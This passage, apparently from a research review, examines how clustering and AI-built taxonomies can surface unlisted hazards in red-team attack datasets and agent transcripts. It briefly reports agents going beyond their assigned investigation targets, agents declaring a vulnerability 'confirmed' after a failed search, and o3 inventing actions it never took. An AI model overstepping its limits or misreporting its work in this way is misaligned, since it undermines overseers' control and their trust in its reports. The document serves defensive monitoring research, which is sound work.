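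The themes included offensive language, advice on violence, subtle misinformation and, in one small group, animal abuse. Another group contained 916 attempts to obtain personal information, or 2.4% of the dataset. Because of this group, Ganguli and colleagues wrote a filter that removed possible personal data before releasing the dataset.

The harms may have been so visible because Anthropic asked the workers to keep to a single topic in each attack, and that topic probably dominated most transcripts. More heavily disguised attacks might not have formed such distinct clusters.

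The workers' pay also affected the map. They earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some produced attacks quickly by changing a word or two in a template. These nearly identical attacks can form a dense group that reflects one person's routine. About 50 of the workers wrote around 80% of the dataset.

A map also can't show an attack that nobody tried. The models were trained partly on Python code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs. Anthropic's staff found other kinds of successful attack that were missing from the workers' data, including some based on role-play. Clustering users' conversations has a similar limit, but users bring purposes that a tester might not imagine.

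Before each attack, the workers wrote a short description of what they planned to do. These descriptions would be worth clustering because the workers knew what each attack was for. They resemble the summaries of P and R, except that no model has to infer the purpose of a disguised attack to write them.

Anthropic labelled a random sample of 1,000 attacks separately from the map. Three reviewers read each transcript and could give it up to two of 20 topic tags. The researchers had compiled the tags from published taxonomies of harm, industry guidelines for content moderation, and their own reading of the 100 most harmful conversations. They don't list the map as a source. "Animal abuse" is both a group on the map and a tag, but that doesn't show that one led to the other.

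Reviewers often chose the tag "Other". Ganguli and colleagues infer from this that a fixed set of tags is unlikely to be comprehensive, and suggest that people may discover attacks no taxonomy covers yet. A search for new hazards could start with the attacks tagged "Other".

### WildTeaming separates the request from the tactics

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, describes a method that splits each attack into its two parts before clustering. The method uses real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users had not been hired to attack the models.

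The researchers started with conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. They ran the prompts through a model with only light safety training and kept the 16,854 whose replies a safety classifier labelled harmful. They read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics, or ways of asking. For every prompt, GPT-4 then wrote out the underlying request in plain terms and listed the tactics it identified, naming and defining any that were not among the 35.

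GPT-4 found 105,438 instances of tactics, an average of 6.3 per prompt. Many were the same tactic under different names, so the researchers embedded the definitions instead of the names. They then merged tactics whose definitions had a similarity of at least 0.75, which left 5,688 clusters. The embeddings only remove duplicates, because GPT-4 has already identified the tactics. A single attack can appear in six clusters, which suits attacks that combine several techniques.

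When the researchers processed the two collections separately, they got 2,526 and 3,903 clusters, or 6,429 in total. Processing the collections together gave 5,688, only 741 fewer, so most tactics seem to have appeared in just one collection. More conversations would therefore probably have revealed more tactics, although some of the 5,688 clusters may be near-duplicates that fell just short of the threshold.

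This is discovery, since the list grew from 35 entries to thousands, including some that earlier work had not systematically described. But the new entries describe ways of asking. The plain request that GPT-4 wrote for each prompt is more useful for finding hazards, because a team could cluster those requests without the wording that disguised them.

Even then, the filters would limit what the team could find. The moderation tool had to flag the conversation containing a prompt, and the classifier had to classify the reply as harmful. Both tools look for harms that somebody has already described, so a hazard that neither detected would never have reached GPT-4.

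### Fourteen or twenty-four clusters with HDBSCAN

Two analyses from 2026 cluster the plain requests behind attacks, without their disguises. These analyses are therefore a fairer test of whether clustering can find a new harm.

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) took 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics from WildTeaming's data and had a program choose combinations to try on several models. They then clustered the requests that had succeeded against Llama 3 70B, and clustered the tactics separately. They used HDBSCAN, which leaves isolated points unassigned, with a minimum cluster size of 15.

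When the program explored widely, the requests formed 14 clusters and the tactics formed nine. When it concentrated on what had already worked, the requests formed 24 narrower clusters, with more about medicine and health. Zymet and colleagues report that both sets of request clusters largely overlap with WildTeaming's existing harm categories.

That match is weak evidence that the existing categories are complete. Zymet and colleagues describe the requests as mined from the internet, but *WildTeaming at Scale* calls the released dataset synthetic and says that its plain harmful requests span established risk categories. If the requests came from a list of harms, a clustering that works well should recover that list, and a hazard missing from the list would be unlikely to appear in the data.

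The minimum cluster size of 15 requests, about 1% of the wide search's 1,552 successes, also excludes small categories. Eight requests for a new hazard could not form their own cluster, however distinctive they were.

The narrower search had 4,500 successes but used only 1,052 different requests, so each request succeeded about four times on average. If the researchers clustered every success, a single request that worked 15 times could form its own cluster. Some of the 24 clusters may therefore exist only because requests were repeated. Removing duplicates before clustering would give a better idea of how many kinds of harm there are.

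The six largest clusters from the wide search account for 76% of the requests. A new hazard would more likely be in the remaining 24%, among the eight smaller clusters or the unassigned requests. The large clusters also need checking, because their names can misdescribe the harm. The example given for "financial fraud" is a request for details of a named person's investments, which looks more like a privacy violation. The embedding probably grouped it by its financial subject.

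### Fourteen clusters for fourteen categories

Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 125 requests related to cybercrime with 912 sets of tactics. Six language models voted to assign each original request to one of 14 categories, including "Other". The researchers then embedded the original requests and ran k-means with k = 14 to match the number of categories.

The 114,912 clustered rows are mostly copies. The total is 125 × 912 plus another 912 rows. Dividing each category's published count by 912 shows roughly how many of the 125 requests k-means put in it.

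| Category | Requests | Clusters containing them |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 71 | 12 |
| Other | 12 | 8 |
| Social engineering | 11 | 4 |
| Phishing | 6 | 2 |
| Keylogging | 5 | 1 |
| Remote code execution | 5 | 3 |
| Password cracking | 1 | 1 |
| Privilege escalation | 1 | 1 |

With the additional 912 rows, malware appears in 13 of the 14 clusters. Hossain and colleagues suggest that broad categories such as malware and social engineering are spread across clusters because they are more diverse. They say that most categories cluster well, citing keylogging, password cracking and privilege escalation, and conclude that the clustering validates their taxonomy.

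Only keylogging is good evidence for this, because password cracking and privilege escalation each consist of one request repeated 912 times. Identical texts have identical embeddings, so k-means could not have split either group.

The privilege-escalation request also shares its cluster with 27 malware requests. Anyone naming that cluster from its contents would call it "malware", and the smaller category would disappear even though all its rows are in one place. Another category, "fileless attack", has just two rows, both in a cluster of 14,790 rows mostly about malware and phishing. This clustering would not have revealed that category if the researchers hadn't already defined it.

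Setting k to the number of existing categories leaves no spare cluster for a new one. A new category can appear only if k-means merges some of the old ones, and even then k-means may use the freed cluster to subdivide malware, which makes up more than half of the data.

All 1,824 rows in one cluster have the label "Other". That is twice 912, so the cluster probably consists of two requests. Hossain and colleagues don't comment on it, but it is the most interesting cluster for someone looking for hazards, because both the vote and the embeddings separated these requests from the known types of attack, and a person could read them in a minute. They may still be familiar, since "Other" here only means that they fit none of 13 kinds of cyberattack. The remaining ten "Other" requests are spread over seven clusters that are mixed or dominated by other categories, where an analyst who reads only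 cluster names would miss them.

### From a cluster to a hazard list

There seems to be no published case of a cluster of attacks leading to a new entry in a hazard list. In the nearest examples, Anthropic's map led to a filter for personal data, and WildTeaming's clusters added tactics.

Researchers usually build hazard lists from other lists. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), which tests tools for detecting misuse, combines existing taxonomies into 11 categories meant to cover every harm discussed in the literature. *DANGERLENS* (2026), which looks for dangerous concepts inside models, draws eight kinds of harm from earlier benchmarks and fixes them before examining any outputs. Fixing the categories first keeps the researchers from fitting them to their results, but it also means they can't add a category if the outputs contain a new kind of harm.

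Shared standards also discourage new categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) bases its seven categories on the 12 hazards of AILuminate, a standard from the industry group MLCommons. It argues that results from an improvised taxonomy can't be compared across systems. That is a good reason to measure with a standard, but a team can still keep a separate, provisional list of whatever the standard doesn't describe.

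Small categories can also disappear after somebody has named them. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) reduces the 19 categories that came with a set of attacks to 12. It drops espionage, with 18 attacks, and tax evasion, with 26, because they are too small for stable statistics. It merges five others into larger categories. For example, animal abuse becomes part of "violence and harm", and self-harm becomes part of "hate speech", where someone who read only the final list would not look for it.

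No case has been published, but companies may have used a cluster this way, since they can add entries to internal lists without announcing them. Ganguli and colleagues note that most organisations that run red-team exercises have strong incentives not to share their findings.

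## Taxonomies built and revised by agents: Agentic Clustering and Taxi

Clio builds every hierarchy with the same sequence of steps, and TnT-LLM reviews its categories after every batch, even if the last few batches changed nothing. Some systems from 2026 instead use agents, which are language models that use tools and choose their own next step. An agent can search the collection, read some texts, split or merge categories, test the result and decide whether to look again.

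Löwe and Silcock give an example from Banking77, a collection of 3,080 questions from customers of an online bank. Their system's first draft had categories for forgotten PINs, blocked PINs and first PINs, but none for customers who knew their PIN and wanted to change it. One agent found that such questions fitted the existing categories badly. A second agent searched the collection, found 40 of them and recommended a new category. TnT-LLM might also have detected the gap, but it can't search for more examples and only gets them if they appear in later batches.

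### An orchestrator and five kinds of agent

In Löwe and Silcock's system, Agentic Clustering, an orchestrator reviews the work so far and chooses which kind of agent to run next. It doesn't read the collection itself.

| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
| Proposer | Reads a random sample of texts and drafts categories |
| Synthesizer | Merges the drafts into one taxonomy |
| Auditor | Tries to assign texts that no agent has sampled yet |
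| Investigator | Searches for texts that could settle a specific doubt, then recommends a change or none |
| Critic | Looks for overlaps, gaps, uneven breadth, unclear boundaries and poor descriptions |

Six or seven proposers usually work in parallel. The orchestrator gives each a different instruction, such as splitting categories finely or grouping texts by action instead of by object. If only one proposer finds a category, the synthesizer keeps it but marks it as less certain. Keeping such categories is useful when searching for hazards, because a rare hazard will seldom appear in more than one sample.

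The auditor gives each assignment a confidence score from 1 to 5, or answers "none" if no category fits. When scores are low, the orchestrator sends an investigator, which can recommend merging, splitting, renaming, adding or removing categories. After a structural change, the auditor tests the taxonomy again on fresh texts.

The number of rounds is not fixed. The orchestrator stops when the critic has no serious objections, the audit's coverage exceeds 85%, and every category has an average confidence of at least 4. It can also stop when the last two or three actions haven't improved anything. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then assigns every text in the collection to a category or to "none".

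Users can set a range for the number of categories and state their intent in plain words, for example "cluster by issue type". Every agent receives this intent and follows it in ambiguous cases, so the intent has much the same role as the goal in GoalEx.

### Real categories that the agents merged away

The orchestrator can't finish until the auditor has assigned at least five texts to every category. This helps filter out categories that a proposer suggested without any basis in the texts, but it also makes small categories harder to keep.

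For a collection of 4,156 question titles from 121 Stack Exchange forums, the first draft of the taxonomy had separate categories for three blockchain platforms: Ethereum, EOSIO and Tezos. Repeated audits found only one to four titles each for EOSIO and Tezos. An investigator decided these two categories had too few titles, and the system merged all three into "Smart-contract platform development".

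EOSIO and Tezos each had a real forum, with 19 and 15 titles in the collection. Fewer than half of those titles named the platform, so the auditor could recognise only a few. Löwe and Silcock count the merger as a mistake, because the agents treated a shortage of recognisable titles as evidence that the categories weren't real. The same could happen to a category for a hazard if most users don't reveal what they want. Fifteen titles out of 4,156 equals about 360 conversations in 100,000, far more than the eight spying requests in earlier examples.

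Re-examining the texts worked better when they stated their subject. In a collection of requests to voice assistants, only two of five sampled requests about traffic were in the traffic category, and the orchestrator asked whether to merge that category with navigation. The investigator found at least 16 requests about traffic itself, such as "what is the traffic like now", so it kept the categories separate and recommended clearer descriptions for both.

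### Results on seven collections

Löwe and Silcock compared the system with seven others using the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which also appeared in the tests of Clio-like systems. Its formula is

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E).

S is the number of pairs of texts that both the system and the correct answer put together. E is the number expected by chance, and M is the average of the number of pairs the system puts together and the number the correct answer does. In the earlier example where k-means put the spying request with the scams, there are 15 possible pairs. The correct groups contain four of them, and the k-means groups contain seven, including the same four. This gives S = 4, E = 4 × 7 / 15 = 1.87, M = (4 + 7) / 2 = 5.5 and the index of 0.59.

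When the researchers supplied the correct number of categories, Agentic Clustering had the highest ARI on six of the seven collections. Its average was 47% above that of the next-best method, k-means on OpenAI's embeddings. The exception was 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, where it scored 0.46 and k-means scored 0.49. Forcing exactly 20 categories may have hurt it there, since three runs with a looser target averaged 0.57. On a collection of Reddit comments sorted by emotion, it came first with only 0.08, barely better than chance.

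The comparison leaves out TnT-LLM because Microsoft hasn't released its code. It includes TopicGPT and a method by Huang and He, which also have language models write the categories. Both divided collections too finely or too coarsely. The table shows how many categories each system produced when given no target number.

| Collection | Correct number | TopicGPT | Huang and He | Agentic Clustering |
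|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 77 | 5 | 131 | 72 |
| Voice requests by intent | 60 | 15 | 172 | 57 |
| Voice requests by domain | 18 | 12 | 476 | 16 |
| Stack Exchange titles | 121 | 30 | 2,764 | 35 |

The two rows of voice requests contain the same 2,974 texts, and Huang and He's method received the same prompt both times, so the difference between 172 and 476 categories came from chance. Löwe and Silcock explain that a fixed prompt to "categorize" texts doesn't specify how broad the categories should be. Both older methods can take sample categories as a guide, but Löwe and Silcock didn't provide any because the samples would have come from the correct answers.

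Agentic Clustering did better partly because it was told whether to group by intent or domain. It still produced far too few categories for the Stack Exchange titles, with an ARI of 0.18, compared with 0.46 when it was given an approximate number of categories. A team looking for unlisted hazards has no correct number to give it. Sorting 77 kinds of banking question into five categories would hide most of them, and sorting 4,156 titles into 2,764 categories would save almost no reading.

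### How much the agents' decisions contributed

The gain over older methods seems to come mostly from the proposers and the synthesizer. When Löwe and Silcock skipped the auditor, investigator and critic, the average ARI fell by only 0.01. An ordinary program could run several proposers and merge their drafts without an orchestrator.

The later agents mattered more when the first draft was poor. The researchers halved each proposer's sample and measured error as the difference between the number of categories and the correct number, summed over the seven collections. The error in the first drafts rose from 26 to 57, but the later agents reduced it to 19, slightly below the 21 reached with full samples. The orchestrator achieved this by running about a third more investigations, which a fixed schedule wouldn't do.

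The evidence that stating an intent helps is weaker. Leaving it out lowered the average ARI by 0.05, but the whole drop came from CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant on which scores vary a lot between runs. The average for the other six collections hardly changed.

That variation comes from how the runs handled requests outside the known categories. CLINC150 deliberately includes 1,000 requests that fit none of its 150 categories. In one run, the system left 891 of them in the remainder. In another, the agents noticed patterns among the leftover requests, created categories such as "household how-to", and assigned 711 of the 1,000 to named categories. The second result counts as a serious error under the ARI, but a safety team searching for hazards would probably prefer it, because the agents looked for new categories among texts that the known ones didn't describe.

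The seven collections contain about 82,000 texts, most of them a single sentence. Processing them cost between $246 and $314 at ordinary prices, compared with $0.39 for k-means on OpenAI's embeddings. Most of that was for Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote and revised the taxonomies. Löwe and Silcock recommend running the system only under a flat-rate Claude subscription of about $100 a month. The agents read only samples, so the cost of the taxonomy doesn't grow with the number of texts, but they can miss a hazard that appears in very few of them.

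### Taxi sorts single steps

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report from the security company Rival, describes a system for sorting records of AI agents at work. Each record, or run, is a sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results. According to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, one record can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Taxi assigns each step of an agent's run to a cluster, whereas Clio assigns whole conversations. If an agent takes 49 permitted steps and one forbidden one, a summary of the run may omit the forbidden step, but Taxi can group it with similar steps from other runs. But some harms only become apparent when several steps are considered together. Taxi partly makes up for this by letting analysts study which clusters tend to follow one another.

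A coding agent builds the taxonomy. Its instructions are to explore the records with database queries and lists of distinctive words, then propose clusters. For each cluster, it reads steps near the centre, steps at the edge and a varied sample. It splits a cluster if the steps at the edge show a different activity, and merges two clusters if they share a theme. It names all the clusters together at the end so that the names contrast with one another. The instructions call for "clean coverage over forced coverage", so the agent can leave a step unassigned if it fits no cluster.

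Each level of the tree can use a different method to assign steps. Dar compares three, with a generative language model as a reference.

| Method | Cost per step | After the taxonomy changes | Coverage | What defines a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Low, paid once | Cheap to reassign | Full | Closeness to a centre |
| Text patterns | None | Cheap to reassign | Partial | Wording |
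| Decision model | Medium | Run the model again | Full | A written definition |
| Generative model | High | Run the model again | Full | A written definition |

Text patterns suit agents' records because tools repeat the same error messages and commands. A decision model, such as TypeSafe AI's Jev, chooses between given answers and returns probabilities without writing any text. Calling its coverage "full" is slightly misleading because, although the model can judge every step, it may choose "None of these", and Taxi then leaves the step at the level above. Only the embedding method always assigns a category.

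The method also affects what the categories describe. Dar built two taxonomies from the same records of agents checking software for vulnerabilities. Text patterns grouped the agents' steps by what the agent was doing, such as tracing data or recovering from an error. K-means on embeddings grouped them by the subject of the code, such as database queries or web forms. This resembles the TnT-LLM experiment, in which embeddings captured topic better than intent.

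Several parts of Taxi are still experimental. Dar has not tested decision models end to end, either for assigning steps or for checking runs. Another experimental feature uses a decision model to determine when the taxonomy needs a new category and a language model to write it. This feature also drops any category whose share of steps falls below a set minimum, so it could remove a category for a rare hazard. Taxi also still needs extra work to handle systems of several cooperating agents.

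There is also no measured comparison between taxonomies built by the coding agent and plain k-means clusters. Dar reports that the agent makes the clusters substantially more precise but gives no figures. In practice, most of the useful discoveries came from plain k-means.

### When the behaviour changes and the taxonomy doesn't

A published version of a Taxi taxonomy never changes, and any edit creates a new version. Taxi assigns new steps by the existing rules. This makes counts from different months comparable, but Dar warns that an old taxonomy "can force a stale lens on new data".

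The risk depends on the assignment method. If agents start copying passwords into public files, a taxonomy that uses embeddings will put these steps in the nearest old cluster, perhaps "Writing configuration files", and nothing will look wrong. With text patterns, the steps may match nothing and stay unassigned. A decision model might put them under "None of these". With the last two methods, a team could treat growth in the number of steps that fit no category as a sign that the taxonomy needs revising. It could then publish a new version and sort the old steps again, which costs little with embeddings or patterns but requires paying to run a decision model a second time.

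*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaMAST, a method that revises the taxonomy as the agents change. AdaMAST reads an agent system's records and writes a list of "failure codes", each with a name, a definition and the evidence to look for. The codes fall under three fixed headings: failures of the whole system, failures of a particular role within it, and failures of knowledge about the task.

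Before anyone uses the list, four language models apply it to five records that were not used to write it. The list passes if the models agree on the broad area of failure with an average kappa of at least 0.75 and the codes cover at least 70% of what the models find. Otherwise, AdaMAST merges overlapping codes, adds missing ones or changes labels, then repeats the test, for up to five rounds. Later revisions make the same kinds of edits to the list, based on recent records.

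This test measures whether models can apply the codes consistently. As Cemri and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the codes are correct. It also uses at most 25 records, so a code for a rare failure may never come up.

The researchers checked the codes against human judgement using 117 records that four software engineers had labelled with a handmade list of 20 categories. A panel of language models agreed with the engineers more closely when it used AdaMAST's codes (a kappa of 0.68) than when it used the engineers' own list (0.52). These figures measure agreement on broad areas of failure, so they don't show that each specific code was right.

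Among lists written for six different subjects, two lists shared on average 14% of the codes that appeared in either. A team that applied one system's list to another system would therefore miss most of the specific failures. The broad families overlapped more, at 50%.

In one long experiment, a program repeatedly rewrote a group of agents that solved olympiad problems. Midway through, 28 codes were in use, and by the 92nd version 12 of them no longer applied to any record. Someone tracking performance could reasonably drop those codes, but a safety team should keep them because a later version might bring the old behaviour back.

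### Does each category belong under its parent?

An analyst who browses a hierarchy from the top will only find a category if it is under a sensible parent. For example, they would miss "Read a partner's messages secretly" if it were under "Phone repairs". The ARI can't detect this kind of misplacement because it compares only one level of groups at a time.

*TaxCE* (Mukku, Nanda and Pyati, 2026) proposes three measures for hierarchies of customer feedback. All three use the cosine similarity of embeddings, and average similarities are multiplied by 100. The scores below are for product reviews from the online shop Flipkart. They compare the paper's method with a simpler one in which a language model names clusters.

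| Measure | Definition | TaxCE | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | 100 minus the average similarity between pairs of lowest-level topics | 85.7 | 74.1 |
| Exhaustivity | Percentage of extracted passages with a similarity of at least 0.65 to some topic | 78.3 | 58.4 |
| Granularity | Average similarity between each passage and its closest topic | 76.1 | 60.7 |

Adding topics cannot lower the second or third score, because each passage keeps its closest match or gains a closer one. TaxCE produced more than 1,800 topics for Flipkart, while the researchers limited two of the other methods to 50, so those comparisons partly reflect the number of topics. A hundred near-duplicates would hardly affect exclusivity, the score that should penalise repetition, because it is an average over all pairs of topics, and 1,800 topics form about 1.6 million pairs.

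None of the three scores depends on the upper levels. If someone moved "Fast Battery Drain" from "Hardware Issues" to "Late Deliveries", all three would stay the same. Mukku and colleagues argue that distinct topics at the bottom ensure distinct parents, but even if that is true, a topic could still be under the wrong parent.

They check this separately by having a language model read every path from the top of the tree to the bottom. The model flags a path if a step isn't a sensible narrowing or if the feedback doesn't support the combination of topics. This is the right kind of check, but the researchers don't report how many paths failed. Three people also rated how easy the trees were to navigate, giving TaxCE 4.3 out of 5 and the rival 3.3. An overall rating could still be high if one category in 1,800 were badly misplaced.

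*SC-Taxo* tries to prevent such mistakes when it names the categories. One of its examples is "Mathematical Concepts" as a child of "Supervised Learning", which a model created after processing a paper that called one algorithm a mathematical concept. To name a child category, a language model is given the tree's title, the parent's title and the child's papers. It is also given the names of neighbouring categories, so that the new name doesn't overlap with them and has a similar level of detail.

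The researchers score the result by comparing it with a tree made by experts. Catalogue edit distance similarity (CEDS) measures how many additions, deletions and replacements would turn one tree into the other, adjusted for the size of the trees. Hierarchical structure retention (HSR) takes pairs of papers and finds the lowest category in each tree that contains both. If that category is two levels down in the experts' tree but one level down in the generated tree, the pair scores one half.

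| Method | Normalised mutual information | CEDS | HSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-Taxo | 50.2 | 28.7 | 75.3 |
| CAM-Taxo | 60.1 | 23.8 | 74.5 |
| GoalEx | 46.7 | 23.2 | 70.5 |
| TnT-LLM | 51.6 | 19.1 | 69.9 |

TnT-LLM scored slightly higher than SC-Taxo on normalised mutual information, which measures how well the papers are grouped but ignores the hierarchy. However, TnT-LLM's tree was the least like the experts' of the four in the table, so a good grouping score is weak evidence of a good tree. Even SC-Taxo's 28.7 is far from the maximum of 100.

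Neither tree measure isolates errors in assigning categories to parents. CEDS combines these errors with missing and badly named categories, and HSR doesn't use names, so swapping the names of two parents would leave it unchanged. The researchers also didn't test their tree with only the parent-child step removed, so that step's contribution is unknown.

Both measures need a finished expert tree, and CEDS counts any category the experts left out as an error, even a real one. A team looking for hazards could instead adapt the intruder test that Chang and colleagues used on word lists. Readers would see four children of one parent and one category from elsewhere, and try to pick the odd one out. If they often picked one of the four children, that child would probably be misplaced.

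Another weakness of SC-Taxo for this purpose is that it removes concepts whose papers are spread over many clusters, on the assumption that a language model invented them. It would therefore remove a category of spying requests scattered among clusters about phones, relationships and software.

### What the searches found about agents' misbehaviour

Dar describes five problems that Rival found in clusters of steps while using Taxi itself. Only one was misbehaviour in the usual sense. Agents told to investigate a particular target had gone beyond it. Each run still looked successful, and the repetition was visible only in the cluster. The other four problems were a faulty search tool, a missing program, an expired authentication token and thousands of repeated lookups of the same information. Dar calls these accounts anecdotal and doesn't give the size of the clusters or the number of false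 leads.

In the vulnerability records, four models had each checked about 2,700 warnings from a program that scans code for security flaws. A decision model rated 11,760 steps for mistakes, and Taxi's experimental feature sorted the worst 594 into 28 categories. In one family of mistakes, the agents treated a failed or empty search as evidence. One agent declared after a failed search that it had "confirmed the vulnerability".

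| Model | Conclusions from a failed or empty search, per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.6 |

These rates are lower bounds because Taxi categorized only the highest-rated 5% of steps. For the same reason, a mistake the decision model didn't detect could not become a category.

Docent, from the AI research lab Transluce, also starts by having a language model answer a question about each run, then clusters the answers. In Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, for example, the question is whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and the clusters group the attempts by cause. Clio uses facets in a similar way, and both methods depend on asking a good question.

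Early uses of Docent revealed both faults in tests and odd model behaviour. Transluce's *Introducing Docent* reports that agents on InterCode, a programming benchmark, kept trying to use software packages that weren't installed. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, so some of its failures had been caused by the test setup. After failing repeatedly at another task, GPT-4o produced nonsense about "chestnut facts". *Welcome to Docent* mentions that Transluce also used Docent to study the tendency of OpenAI's o3 to invent actions.

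Transluce has since moved towards letting agents direct the analysis. According to its *Search and clustering* page, the lab no longer recommends that feature as the main way to work. Instead, a coding agent writes a plan that combines database queries with steps where a language model reads records. The lab presented this approach in *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) as a way to make such analysis verifiable. An agent may take a different route each time, so a reader needs a record of what it read.

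Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes the plan as an "audit trail" that links each claim to the runs behind it. But each step can cite only the items passed directly to it, so if a step receives summaries of runs, a reader has to trace the citations back through earlier steps to reach the runs.

The same page suggests asking the agent to keep dividing clusters of failures until each describes a problem specific enough for a developer to fix. This could separate a new hazard from a broad category, but the suggested prompt also asks for "prevalent" failures. A safety team would need to remove that word because it could lead the agent to ignore rare failures.

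AdaMAST has stronger evidence that its categories are useful. On 50 programming tasks, each attempted three times, giving Claude Code a list of its own typical failures raised its success rate from 64.0% to 70.7%. A general list of 14 failures raised it to 67.3%. Claude Code also showed some bad habits less often, such as ignoring import or syntax errors when checking its own work.

But AdaMAST defines a failure as a departure from the intended outcome. The agents in Rival's records that exceeded their limits still completed their tasks, so a list built from failed runs might have had no code for exceeding limits.

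## One rare hazard followed through three pipelines

Suppose a safety team has 10,000 red-team attacks. In ten of them, the tester tries to get a model to write letters in the voice of someone's dead mother, so that the sender can talk the grieving family into handing over money. Nobody has named this kind of attack. Another 90 attacks involve a familiar fraud, in which the sender poses as a living relative who urgently needs cash. The example is fictional, including the assumption that no hazard list has an entry for the letters.

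### Clio's design: a hundred clusters

With k = 100, Clio's k-means step produces clusters of 100 attacks on average. In the best case, all ten letters are in one cluster with the 90 familiar frauds. The chance that Claude's naming sample of 50 summaries misses all ten is

(50/100) × (49/99) × … × (41/91) ≈ 0.0006.

Claude therefore reads five letters on average, and at least one about 99.9% of the time. But five out of 50 are too few to affect the name, as with the spying requests among questions about phones. A reviewer would call "Impersonate relatives to obtain money" accurate because it fits all 100 attacks. Claude's tendency to name a cluster after its most alarming contents might reveal the letters in ordinary traffic, but here the other 90 attacks are about as alarming.

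In the worst case, the testers used ten different disguises and the letters are in ten clusters. Claude still reads about five of them, but each is in a separate prompt, as one of 50 summaries. The letters lack the frequency and uniformity that exposed failures in the agent records Dar studied.

K-means is also unlikely to give the letters their own cluster. Splitting a cluster into parts of a and b texts, whose centres are a distance d apart, lowers the total squared distance by

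d² × ab / (a + b).

Separating the ten letters from the 90 frauds lowers the total by 9d². Halving another cluster of 100, with the halves D apart, lowers it by 25D². Separating the letters is the better split only if d is more than five-thirds of D. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) calls the general pattern the "uniform effect," in which k-means and many of its variants produce clusters of similar size even when the real groups differ greatly in size.

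Other settings can exclude small groups entirely. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on bioinformatics, used HDBSCAN to cluster descriptions of failures, with a minimum cluster size of 60, so a group of ten could not form its own cluster. A model then named each cluster from its eight most central descriptions, with three from the boundary for contrast. Letters at the edge of a fraud cluster would be unlikely to affect a name chosen this way.

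### TnT-LLM's design: fifty batches

TnT-LLM processes summaries in batches of 200, so 10,000 attacks make 50 batches. Each batch has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of containing at least one letter, so we would expect letters in about nine batches. Roughly eight of those nine would have a single letter among their 200 summaries. Wan and colleagues used only 60% of their sample to write the taxonomy and kept the rest for choosing and testing it. With that split, only five or six of 30 batches would contain a letter.

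With a limit of 25 categories, the average category has to hold 400 attacks, 40 times the number of letters. Even if the model adds a category for the letters, four or five batches will typically pass before another letter appears, and the model may merge the category into a broader one when it revises the categories for any of those batches.

Coverage doesn't show the loss. It is 99.9% if only the ten letters go into "Other" and 100% if they go into "Fraud and impersonation" instead, so the taxonomy scores higher when the letters are harder to find. If "Other" were as small as the remainder in the Bing experiment, at least one in five of the attacks in it would be a letter.

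*Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025), a study of election advertising, builds a taxonomy with no fixed limit on the number of topics. It starts with an empty list and shows a model one cluster at a time. The model adds a topic whenever it finds no existing one that describes the cluster adequately. This method would remove the limit of 25, but the letters would still need their own cluster to get a topic, because the model assesses each cluster as a whole from representative documents.

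### GoalEx's design: a fixed number of descriptions

GoalEx needs four to seven prompts to collect 30 to 50 candidate descriptions. If each prompt contains 200 random attacks, the chance that at least one prompt includes a letter is between 55% and 76%. The model must then use one of that prompt's eight candidates on something it may have seen only once.

Suppose the model proposes the description "writes as a dead relative to obtain money". Selecting it lowers the loss by at most 10, 1 for each letter. Because K is fixed, it would have to replace another description, and any description that covers at least 11 otherwise unmatched attacks lowers the loss more. One that covers 200 lowers it by 200. The letters therefore stay in the remainder, which contains 3,400 attacks if coverage is the 66% that Wang and colleagues reported.

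The letters are even less likely to get their own category if GoalEx has already selected a broad description that fits them, such as "impersonates someone". The narrower description would then cover nothing new and create ten overlaps, raising the loss by 5 when λ = 0.5.

Wang and colleagues also tried a version with no fixed K, which adds a penalty of 10 to the loss for every description it selects. In their test, this version selected only eight descriptions for DBpedia's 14 categories, so a penalty of 10 didn't prevent merging there. With ten uncovered letters, selecting a description would leave the loss unchanged, and it would take an eleventh letter to make the description worth selecting. The penalty in effect sets a minimum group size. A team could lower it to 5 to make the letters worth selecting, but so would be every other group of six or more uncovered attacks for which the model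 had proposed a description.

### How long it takes just to read

A remedy should take less effort than reading attacks at random. At one a minute, a person could read all 10,000 in about four working weeks. They would need to read 670 attacks, which takes 11 hours, for an even chance of seeing at least one letter, and about 2,600, which takes 43 hours, for a 95% chance.

Reading texts at random also lets testers estimate the chance that the next text will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of texts read. If six kinds have appeared once each in 500 attacks, the estimate is 1.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on this chance. Testers can check the bound after every text and stop as soon as it is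 low enough, and the statistical guarantee still holds.

The letters make up 0.1% of the collection, so a bound of 1% doesn't rule them out. Lowering the bound below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 random attacks in a row without a new kind, even if the tester checks only once, at the end. The method also depends on the reader recognising a new kind. If the reader files the first letter under "fraud", it counts as a kind already seen.

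### Screening and scoring

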